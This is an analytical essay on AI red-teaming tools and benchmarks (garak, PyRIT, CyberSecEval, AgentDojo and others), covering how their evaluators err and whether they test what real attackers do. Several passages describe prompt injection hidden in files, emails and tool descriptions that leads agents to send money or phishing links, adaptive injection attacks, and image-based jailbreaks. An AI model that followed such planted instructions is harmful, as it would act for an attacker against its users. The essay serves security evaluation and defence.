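CyberSecEval is Meta's scanner for models that write code. In one kind of test, the model must continue from the ten lines before a known piece of insecure code. In another, it must write a program that does the same job from a plain-English description. The evaluator then searches the result for insecure patterns listed by Meta's security experts. One rule flags `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the available space. A simple pattern rule can therefore flag a safe program that checked the length beforehand.

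These are some of the success rates, with margins of error in percentage points:

| Tool and attack type | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks | 73% ± 17 | 39% ± 11 | 59% ± 16 | 55% ± 17 |
| garak, context and continuation | 23% ± 26 | 21% ± 15 | 25% ± 13 | 11% ± 13 |
| Giskard, jailbreaks | 57% ± 11 | 10% ± 13 | 18% ± 7 | 8% ± 3 |
| PyRIT, jailbreaks | 8% ± 0.01 | 7% ± 0.03 | 30% ± 16 | 9% ± 9 |
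| CyberSecEval, jailbreaks | 51% ± 13 | 45% ± 11 | 47% ± 12 | 49% ± 14 |
| CyberSecEval, insecure code | 10% ± 19 | 14% ± 18 | 14% ± 19 | 20% ± 20 |

The largest margin, 26 points, is for garak's context and continuation attacks, which try to draw out a model's biases about groups such as religions. Brokman and colleagues equate it with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. If that is a miss rate, garak missed 37 of every 100 attacks that worked. For insecure code, CyberSecEval's margin was at least as large as the success rate for every model, so the results hardly distinguish models that write secure code from those that don't.

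Brokman and colleagues conclude that PyRIT's evaluators were the most reliable, but some of the error margins look wrong. PyRIT's margin for jailbreaks on Command R is 0.01%, but the team labelled only 120 PyRIT attacks of that type, so a single mistake would be an error of about 0.8%. Perhaps the paper prints a few fractions as percentages, and 0.01 means 1%. If so, Giskard's average margin would be slightly smaller than PyRIT's.

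The team also left out every reply whose outcome was unclear. This made the hand labels more reliable, but it probably made the evaluators seem more accurate than they would be in ordinary use, where ambiguous replies are common. The figures describe the four tools as they were in late 2024, and all four have changed since.

### Why the success rates can't rank the tools

The table gives four jailbreak success rates for GPT-4o: 55%, 49%, 9% and 8%. Garak's rate is about six times PyRIT's, but this doesn't show that its attacks are six times as good, because each tool sent different prompts, pursued different goals and used its own evaluator. A tool can get a high rate if its prompts request something the model gives to anyone, or if its evaluator counts harmless replies as successes. Brokman and colleagues nonetheless call garak's attacks the highest in quality, partly because of these rates.

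Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates: the rates must measure comparable things, and each must be measured accurately. They liken violating the first condition to a medical trial that reports three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for the other. Counting survivors more precisely wouldn't fix that comparison. Red-teaming studies make the same mistake when they compare an attack that had one try at each prompt with one that kept the best of 50 tries.

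The model that came out weakest also depended on the tool. Command R had the highest jailbreak rate of the four models in garak's test, at 73%, but in PyRIT's test its rate was 8%, compared with 30% for Mistral Small. A fair comparison would give each tool the same goals, model and number of tries, and have one team of people judge all the replies.

### Correcting a reported rate

If a tester knows how often an evaluator errs, they can estimate the true success rate. Let r be the reported rate and θ the true one. The evaluator catches a share s of the successful attacks and correctly clears a share c of the unsuccessful ones. The reported successes are a mix of real ones and false alarms:

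r = s·θ + (1 − c)·(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a tool reports a 20% success rate and catches 63% of real successes, as garak did in the worst case above. Brokman and colleagues don't report how often the tool correctly marks failed attacks as failures, so this example assumes 95%. The estimated true success rate is then (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.63 + 0.95 − 1), or about 26%. Out of 1,000 attacks, about 259 would have worked. The tool would have caught 163 of those and raised 37 false alarms, for a reported total of 200.

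The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the tool correctly identifies 95% of unsuccessful attacks. If it identifies only 85%, the estimate falls to about 10%. At 80%, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone would account for the whole reported rate.

This formula comes from a 1978 method for correcting estimates from imperfect tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The evaluator in the example overstates true rates below about 12% and understates higher ones. It would report an attack success rate of 5% for a chatbot that resists every attack and 63% for one that always gives in, which makes strong and weak chatbots look more alike than they are.

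The tester has to label some replies by hand and compare the labels with the evaluator's verdicts to replace the assumption with a measurement. If the tester labels 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful attacks, and the error rates are the same, Lee and colleagues' method gives a range of roughly 17% to 34% for the true rate. Sending many more attacks would narrow this range only slightly, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

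### What repeated attempts change

An attacker can usually try again, so an average success rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Garak now reports this risk separately. According to garak's *Reporting*, hit@k is the share of prompts that would succeed at least once in k tries. If each of five prompts works on one of its five tries, the ordinary success rate is 20%, but hit@5 is 100%.

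The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to work, which is often untrue. Suppose 1% of attempts work on each of two chatbots. On the first, every prompt has a 1% chance of working, while on the second, one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do. After 100 tries at each prompt, about 63% of the prompts will have worked at least once on the first chatbot, but only 1% on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this spread depends on a model's settings. When they made a model's word choices more random, the average success rate on a single try stayed mostly flat, but the rates for individual prompts changed a great deal.

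Sample size also limits what a tester can conclude from finding no successful attacks. If the true success rate is 1%, there is a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent tries (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A tester who sees none can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 tries. These figures assume the evaluator detects every success. If it detects only 63% of them, finding none in 300 tries is compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%.

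Repeated attempts also make false alarms more likely. Suppose the evaluator correctly labels 95% of failed attacks as failures and its mistakes are independent. If a tester makes 100 attempts to get a chatbot to answer one prompt and all of them fail, there is still a 99.4% chance that the evaluator will report at least one success, and many studies would then count the prompt as broken.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that wrongly flagged replies inflated the success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each prompt instead of stopping at the first.

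### Whether the errors have shrunk

In early 2026, garak's default evaluators still made many mistakes. Erez and colleagues, from the same company as Brokman, ran garak 0.13.2 on three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They scored each reply with garak's own evaluator and again with the language model Grok 4.1. The two verdicts differed for more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and for more than half of replies in six of those categories.

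Disagreement alone doesn't show which evaluator is wrong, so the team had another model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in those 22 categories. Measured against its verdicts, garak's evaluators were right 72% of the time and Grok 89%. The gap varied widely:

| Attack category | garak's evaluator | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented software packages | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
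| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Encoded instructions | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Replay of training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |

An evaluator guessing at random would be right about half the time, so the 2% figure suggests that garak's evaluator and GPT-5.2 used nearly opposite definitions of success for misleading claims. GPT-5.2 may make some of the same mistakes as Grok, which would make Grok look more accurate than it is. GPT-5.2 matched human labels on 93% of 200 replies, but the paper's first author assigned those labels. The 72% figure excludes the three categories where garak's evaluators and Grok mostly agreed, so garak's overall accuracy was probably higher.

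More accurate scoring added little to the cost of a scan. Using Grok to score every category added $5.25, and using it only in the categories where it helped most achieved nearly the same accuracy for $1.66.

Judges did far worse on harder material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four safety judges against 6,642 human labels on replies to jailbreaks and other harmful requests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Panels of judges didn't solve the problem, because their members sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

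However, the people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged. The sample left out the plain refusals that make up much of an ordinary scan, so the result can't be used as a general accuracy figure. People confirmed only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) as harmful, so most of the first judge's flags were false alarms. The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.

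Some results are more encouraging. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people classed 136 of 300 replies as unsafe, and GPT-4o classed 150 as unsafe. But totals can be similar even when judges disagree about individual replies. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) compares several judges reply by reply and finds only moderate correlation between them.

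These studies suggest that a strong general-purpose model is now a better evaluator than garak's rules for most of garak's attacks. They don't show that default evaluators have improved, because none of them repeats the 2024 comparison with current versions of all four tools, and a 37% miss rate isn't comparable with 72% accuracy.

Garak's developers have begun testing its detectors against labelled replies, using methods explained in *Detector Quality Metrics*, although some labels come from language models and some detectors remain untested. The confidence intervals in garak's reports now allow for a detector's errors if the developers have measured its accuracy. Otherwise, they are calculated as if the detector made no errors.

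The developers grade each detector by its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of successful attacks it catches. The evaluator in the worked example would score about 0.71, which garak labels "good", even though it misses more than a third of successful attacks.

### When an imperfect scan is still useful

A company often just wants to know whether the new version of its chatbot is safer than the old one, and an inaccurate evaluator can still help with that. The evaluator above would show a real fall from 26% to 10% as a fall from 20% to about 11%, which understates the improvement but still shows that there was one.

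The company must keep the tool's version and settings the same between scans. It should also compare raw success rates, because garak calculates its relative scores from a changing group of reference models. Even then, small improvements are hard to detect. A real fall from 26% to 21% would appear as a drop of about three points, which is too small to distinguish reliably from chance with 1,000 replies from each version.

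The evaluator must also be equally accurate on both versions, which is harder to guarantee. Suppose developers reduce the true success rate from 20% to 15% but also make the chatbot's refusals friendlier. A string matcher no longer recognises some of these refusals, so it correctly marks only 85% of unsuccessful attacks as failed, down from 95%. The reported success rate rises from about 17% to 22%, making the safer chatbot look worse. Correcting both rates with the old error figures widens the false gap, giving 20% for the old version and 30% for the new one.

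Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with real models. Judges were much worse at marking one model's answers to biology questions than another's, and a correction that didn't account for this difference ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model. For the chatbot, this means hand-labelling a sample of replies from both versions before trusting the comparison.

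A scan can also narrow down what people need to review. In the example with 1,000 attacks, a specialist could read the 200 flagged replies, discard the 37 false alarms and pass the other 163 to the developers. Help Net Security warns that people easily mistake a dashboard full of critical findings for security, and that someone has to decide which findings are only scoring errors.

The specialist should also read some of the 800 replies that the tool cleared, because about 96 of them are successful attacks. A random sample of 50 would probably contain about six. Without this check, the company will find out how many false alarms the tool raises but not how many attacks it misses.

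## Whether the tools test what attackers do

A scan can count every successful attack correctly and still leave out the attacks that real attackers use. For example, a company might spend months making its fraud model resist every evasion attack in ART, then lose money to a thief who phones the help desk and pretends to be a customer.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that research on attacking models has drifted away from what criminals do. They criticise academic papers, not tools, but the libraries package the attacks from those papers, so sceptics can extend the argument:

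1. Attackers take the cheapest route that works.
2. The libraries favour small, computed changes to a model's input, which are rarely the cheapest route.
3. A deployed model is one part of a larger system, and attackers can go around it.
4. A model can therefore pass the tests while the system stays easy to attack.

### Evidence that attackers keep it simple

Apruzzese and colleagues looked through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients or computed changes to fool a model.

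Apruzzese and colleagues got data from a security company's phishing detector, a deep-learning system in daily use. In July 2022, human experts had to check about 9,000 phishing pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a sample of 100 that looked like deliberate evasion, the phishers had used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. The researchers say such techniques have been known for decades.

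Apruzzese and colleagues also studied the phishing part of the 2021 evasion contest. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their own knowledge of phishing rather than an attack algorithm. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the winning attack may have taken more of the team's time despite using fewer queries. They also found 88 papers on attacking or defending models at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

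This evidence shows that simple tricks work, but it doesn't rule out the use of computed ones. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. The phishing sample has a similar gap, because it consisted of pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If an attack had made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, no expert would have checked that page. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

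More recent work repeats the claim without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of any known case. It does add a practical reason to expect few cases, because outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and usually can't query it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, of Microsoft's red team, came to a similar view from the attacker's side. They report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. In one test, a model that accepts text and images usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers wrote the same kind of request on top of an image. The team also notes that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than computed attack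 strings. The forum evidence is closer to what attackers do, since a red team's successes show only what would work if someone tried it.

### Feature space and problem space

A tool may also compute a change that no attacker could make, as with the spam filter's word counts. Many security models classify a list of numbers like these counts instead of the file or web page itself. Researchers call the set of possible lists the feature space and the set of real files or pages the problem space.

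Suppose a malware detector reads three numbers from a Windows program, and the malware encrypts its victims' files to hold them for ransom. Ordinary programs contain less random-looking data than malware, which often hides its code by compressing or encrypting it. The invented figures below compare an attack on the list of numbers with something the criminal could do to the file:

| What the detector reads | Original malware | Attack in feature space | Criminal adds 400 KB of plain text |
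|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 400 KB | 400 KB | 800 KB |
| Encryption functions used | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Share of the file that looks random | 80% | 70% | 40% |

The attack in feature space may fool the detector, but the criminal can't necessarily build a program with those features. Removing five of the six encryption functions would probably stop the malware from working. Adding text to the end of the file is easy, because Windows ignores it when the program runs. The added text also halves the share of random-looking data, because the same 320 KB is now part of an 800 KB file. The criminal can't change that share this way without also changing the file size.

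Testing only in feature space can therefore make the detector look too fragile, because the test may include changes that are impossible in a real file. It can also make the detector look too robust, because a small perturbation budget would rule out doubling the file size, which a criminal can do easily. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, states that gradient attacks on such features are usable only if someone can implement the changes in a real file.

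Some attackers might be able to directly change the numbers, or features, that a detector computes from its input. In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) altered both phishing pages and the features computed from them, and the detection rate fell from 0.95 to 0 in the worst case. But changing the features requires access inside the detection system, and an attacker with that much access might be able to switch the detector off.

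### The system around the model

Facebook's spam filter, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies, has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The result doesn't come back immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message helped. A spammer would have trouble even starting a HopSkipJump attack, which needs an answer to each of thousands of queries.

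Suppose an attack fools the final classifier 90% of the time, but the earlier layers stop 99% of attempts. Then 0.9% of attempts would get through. Testing the classifier alone would give a success rate of 90%, a hundred times the rate against the whole filter.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Microsoft's red team found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, in an AI application that processed videos. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video to reach resources on the company's internal network. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The flaw would have remained even if the model had passed every test in garak or PyRIT.

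In a December 2021 post, Microsoft warned against relying too heavily on academic attacks and recommended reviewing the whole life of an AI system, from data collection to deployment, including outside suppliers and plans for recovering from failures. The same post announced more attacks for Counterfit, so Microsoft evidently still thought testing models was worthwhile as part of a wider review.

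### What a scan of a bare language model misses

The complaint about small, computed changes applies much less to language models, because Garak and PyRIT send role play, encoded text and persuasive conversations similar to what people post on forums. The complaint about the surrounding system becomes more serious, because companies now connect these models to email, databases and payments.

Suppose the refund chatbot can read customers' emails, look up their orders and send money. If the engineer scans only the underlying model, the scan will miss at least four kinds of problem:

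- **Indirect prompt injection.** A scan in which the tester plays the user doesn't cover an attacker who hides instructions in an email and never talks to the chatbot.
- **Tool permissions.** The refund tool might pay any amount to any account, with only the chatbot's instructions to prevent it.
- **Stored data.** The bare model has no access to customer records, so it can't leak them during the scan.
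- **Faults in other software.** The FFmpeg flaw is one example. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention another, in which researchers reconstructed encrypted chatbot replies from the lengths of the pieces of text that the service sent.

*How We Evaluate Model Risk* (Hofer, Fischer and Baader, 2026), written for the security company Snyk, argues that nobody can assess a model's risk separately from the agents it powers. One of its test systems is a staff assistant with a database tool that returns any employee's salary. The only protection is a written rule telling the model not to reveal other people's pay. A jailbreak scan might show how often the model breaks such rules, but it is better to make the tool check who is asking.

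Snyk gives each model a risk score from 0 to 1,000, where lower is better. In August 2026, one OpenAI model scored 152 as a chatbot without tools and 91 as the staff assistant. The gap shows how much a score depends on the role the testers chose. Because the tests for the two roles differ, it doesn't prove that tools made the model safer.

Promptfoo and RAMPART can test a complete application, but the company using them has to write the tests. Researchers who want to compare models or defences need a shared set of tasks instead.

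### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built such a set for indirect prompt injection. AgentDojo simulates four applications, with invented data and about 70 tools that an agent can use. Each test combines an ordinary request from a user with something an attacker wants:

| Simulated application | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Combinations | Example of an attacker's goal |
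|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 | Obtain a security code |
| Slack, a workplace chat service | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Online banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

This gives 629 tests. The current version has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

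In an AgentDojo banking test, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. AgentDojo replaces a placeholder in the file with the attacker's instructions. The agent opens the file with one tool, reads the bill and the instructions together, decides which payments to make, and makes them with another tool. A short program then checks the simulated bank's records to determine separately whether the agent did what the user asked and whether the attacker got the money.

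Checking the records avoids many of the evaluator errors described in the previous section, since a payment either happened or didn't. It also avoids a problem specific to prompt injection, where the attacker's instructions might hijack a language-model judge as well as the agent.

AgentDojo also measures how many tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Without this figure, an agent that refused to do anything would look perfectly secure. Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a defence that makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside data. An agent asked to summarize emails, for example, would have no tool for sending them. The defence cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%, but it can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the tests.

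### AgentDojo results in 2026

In 2024 the standard attack succeeded in 92% of the Slack tests against GPT-4o. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that the same attack never succeeded against two newer models in 20 banking tests each. With only 20 tests per model, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

The same study then added a gateway that blocks unauthorised actions. The attack success rate in those runs was zero, but the models did not ignore every injection. They attempted seven actions that would have helped the attacker, including payments and two password changes. The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%.

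Moving the attack can change the result much more. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models with identical malicious text in two places. One was the data a tool returned, such as the contents of a file. The other was the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool does. An attacker could control the description by publishing a useful-looking tool for other people's agents. These are three of the average success rates:

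| Model | Attack in the tool's output | Attack in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

A company that tested only tool outputs would choose GPT-5.4 over GPT-4.1, but testing only descriptions would reverse that choice. Sakib and colleagues found that 35 of the 78 pairs of models changed order in this way. For most models, however, testing only tool outputs would not hide a large weakness. The median model's worse result was only 1.4 percentage points above its result for tool outputs.

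AgentDojo's standard attacks are also fixed text, so they go out of date, as garak's prompts do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a language model that improves its own attacks. The model writes an injection, is given the number of user tasks it hijacked, reasons about what kind of defence might be in place, and writes another. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, stopped every standard attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Progent, which restricts what the agent can do, resisted the adaptive attacks much better.

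Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked better when users left the agent to decide what to do. A payment to a stranger clearly isn't part of the task if the user asked the agent to pay a named person £50, but if the user asked it to deal with whatever is in an email, the attacker's instructions look like the task itself. *AgentDyn* (2026) found a similar effect using more open-ended tests. Attacks on a defended model succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and more than four times as often on *AgentDyn*'s tests.

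Debenedetti and colleagues expected this problem and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks. A low score on the attacks that come with it is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement, like a good AutoAttack score for an image classifier. Even with better attacks, AgentDojo tests how an agent behaves in an invented bank. The engineer would have to add the company's refund system to AgentDojo to test how the chatbot behaves when using it.

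### Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard

AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source tool from the Chinese company Tencent, covers more of the surrounding software. Agent Security Index describes it as a combination of red teaming for agents and three kinds of scan:

- It scans servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data.
- It scans agent skills, packages of instructions and code that teach an agent to do a particular job.
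- It scans the software that runs AI systems for CVEs, the security flaws listed in a public catalogue.

The CVE scan is ordinary vulnerability scanning. It can find an outdated program, like the copy of FFmpeg, only if the scanner's list includes that program. Scanning MCP servers and skills makes sense because attackers can publish malicious ones, and Sakib and colleagues found that some models follow instructions hidden in a tool's description.

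Tencent's tool had 7,447 GitHub stars in November 2026, more than PyRIT, and had a release that month. But a scan for known flaws can't establish whether a refund tool should be able to pay strangers, because the developers may have intended to allow it. The project's maintainers also warn that the scanner's web platform has no authentication, so a company that puts it on the public internet could let outsiders use it to probe the company's systems.

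### What still needs people

Someone has to decide which consequences matter before any of these tools can test for them. AgentDojo's developers wrote its user tasks and success checks by hand and list automating this work as a future improvement. For the refund chatbot, an engineer would need a safe copy of the payment system, realistic customer emails and a rule for which payments count as theft before software could try thousands of injections.

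Attacks that cross several parts of a system are harder still. A tester might notice that the chatbot copies customers' messages into an internal report, and that a second agent reads the report and can change bank details. Each component could pass its own tests, because the weakness lies in how the components connect.

Public competitions are one way to bring more human ingenuity to testing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. To win, they also had to stop the user from noticing. People succeeded against every model. The organiser, Gray Swan, sells AI security testing, but government institutes in Britain and the United States helped design the contest, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. NIST supports such contests because real attackers keep looking for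 new methods and adapt them to each target, which a fixed benchmark can't do.

### The case for testing the worst case

Defenders of the libraries can accept most of the sceptics' evidence and still reject the conclusion, because past incidents show which attacks were worthwhile against past systems. If phishing detectors learn to recognise stretched logos, phishers will move to the next easiest method. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves say that simple jailbreaks are popular because most models are easy to jailbreak, which implies that attackers would change their methods if models became harder to fool.

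Better software also makes computed attacks easier to carry out. Ma and colleagues' attacker needs no gradients or knowledge of the defence, only a place to post text that an agent will read, a way to see when an attack works, and money to rent a language model. The attack uses automated optimisation but produces ordinary text, so simple and computed attacks on language models are becoming harder to distinguish.

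Gradient attacks can also stand in for slower methods that criminals could use. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection that attackers don't compute gradients by pointing out that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best. The gradient saves the tester time by showing which changes are promising. If a gradient attack fails, a random search of the same kind will probably fail too, unless the defence has merely distorted the gradient.

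Worst-case tests also work on defences too new to have a record of real attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined defences that, for the most part, attackers had probably never encountered, so an incident database could not have revealed their flaws. Apruzzese and colleagues criticise some of this research but say its findings are still significant. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

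The sceptics are right, however, about what to test first. An engineer with one week should usually check the refund tool's permissions and software versions before running the HopSkipJump attack on the spam filter. Those checks are quick and cover attacks that are known to work. Worst-case tests of a model are more useful when the model is the main protection for something valuable, as with a malware detector whose verdicts nobody reviews, because an attacker then only has to fool the model.

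### Whether attackers use the toolkits

In MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, the entry *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations* lists CleverHans, ART and Foolbox as research software that an attacker could obtain and use, but it gives no example of a criminal who did so. Apruzzese and colleagues also found no case when they searched the AI Incident Database, though their search covered only reported incidents and predates garak and PyRIT.

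Misuse would be hard to detect. An altered image doesn't usually show which library produced it, so investigators would need the attacker's computer, code or messages. Garak is easier to recognise, because a service could compare incoming text with Garak's published prompts, but a match might come from a customer testing a chatbot before buying it. The lack of well-known cases is therefore weak evidence that attackers avoid the tools.

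Microsoft released Counterfit to make published attacks easier for security staff to use. Criminals could already read the papers describing those attacks, so the release gave them no new knowledge. But if the tool's convenience helps defenders, it should also help some attackers.

Defenders probably gain more from the older libraries than attackers do, because they can inspect their own models, supply suitable test data and run attacks without being blocked. Outsiders usually have none of these advantages. If sceptics are right that criminals prefer simple tricks such as stretching a logo to gradient-based attacks, the libraries offer criminals little they want. They would also help defenders less, because defenders would be testing for attacks that seldom happen.

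The risk is greater with tools for language models, because they automate attacks that people already use. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that PyRIT could do harm as well as good, but released it so that other organisations could find flaws in their own systems. Debenedetti and colleagues also accept that attackers could use AgentDojo to develop new injections, but think the benefits of a reliable benchmark largely outweigh this. These are the judgements of people who wanted to release their work, and neither team measured the harm or the benefit.

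Toolmakers could compromise by publishing the software immediately but withholding the newest attacks until the affected companies have had time to respond, as security researchers often do with ordinary software flaws. Delay works less well for jailbreaks because they are harder to fix. A software company can usually correct a faulty line of code, but a developer may have to retrain a model to block a jailbreak, and slightly different wording may still get through. Keeping an attack secret for long would also prevent other companies from testing for it.
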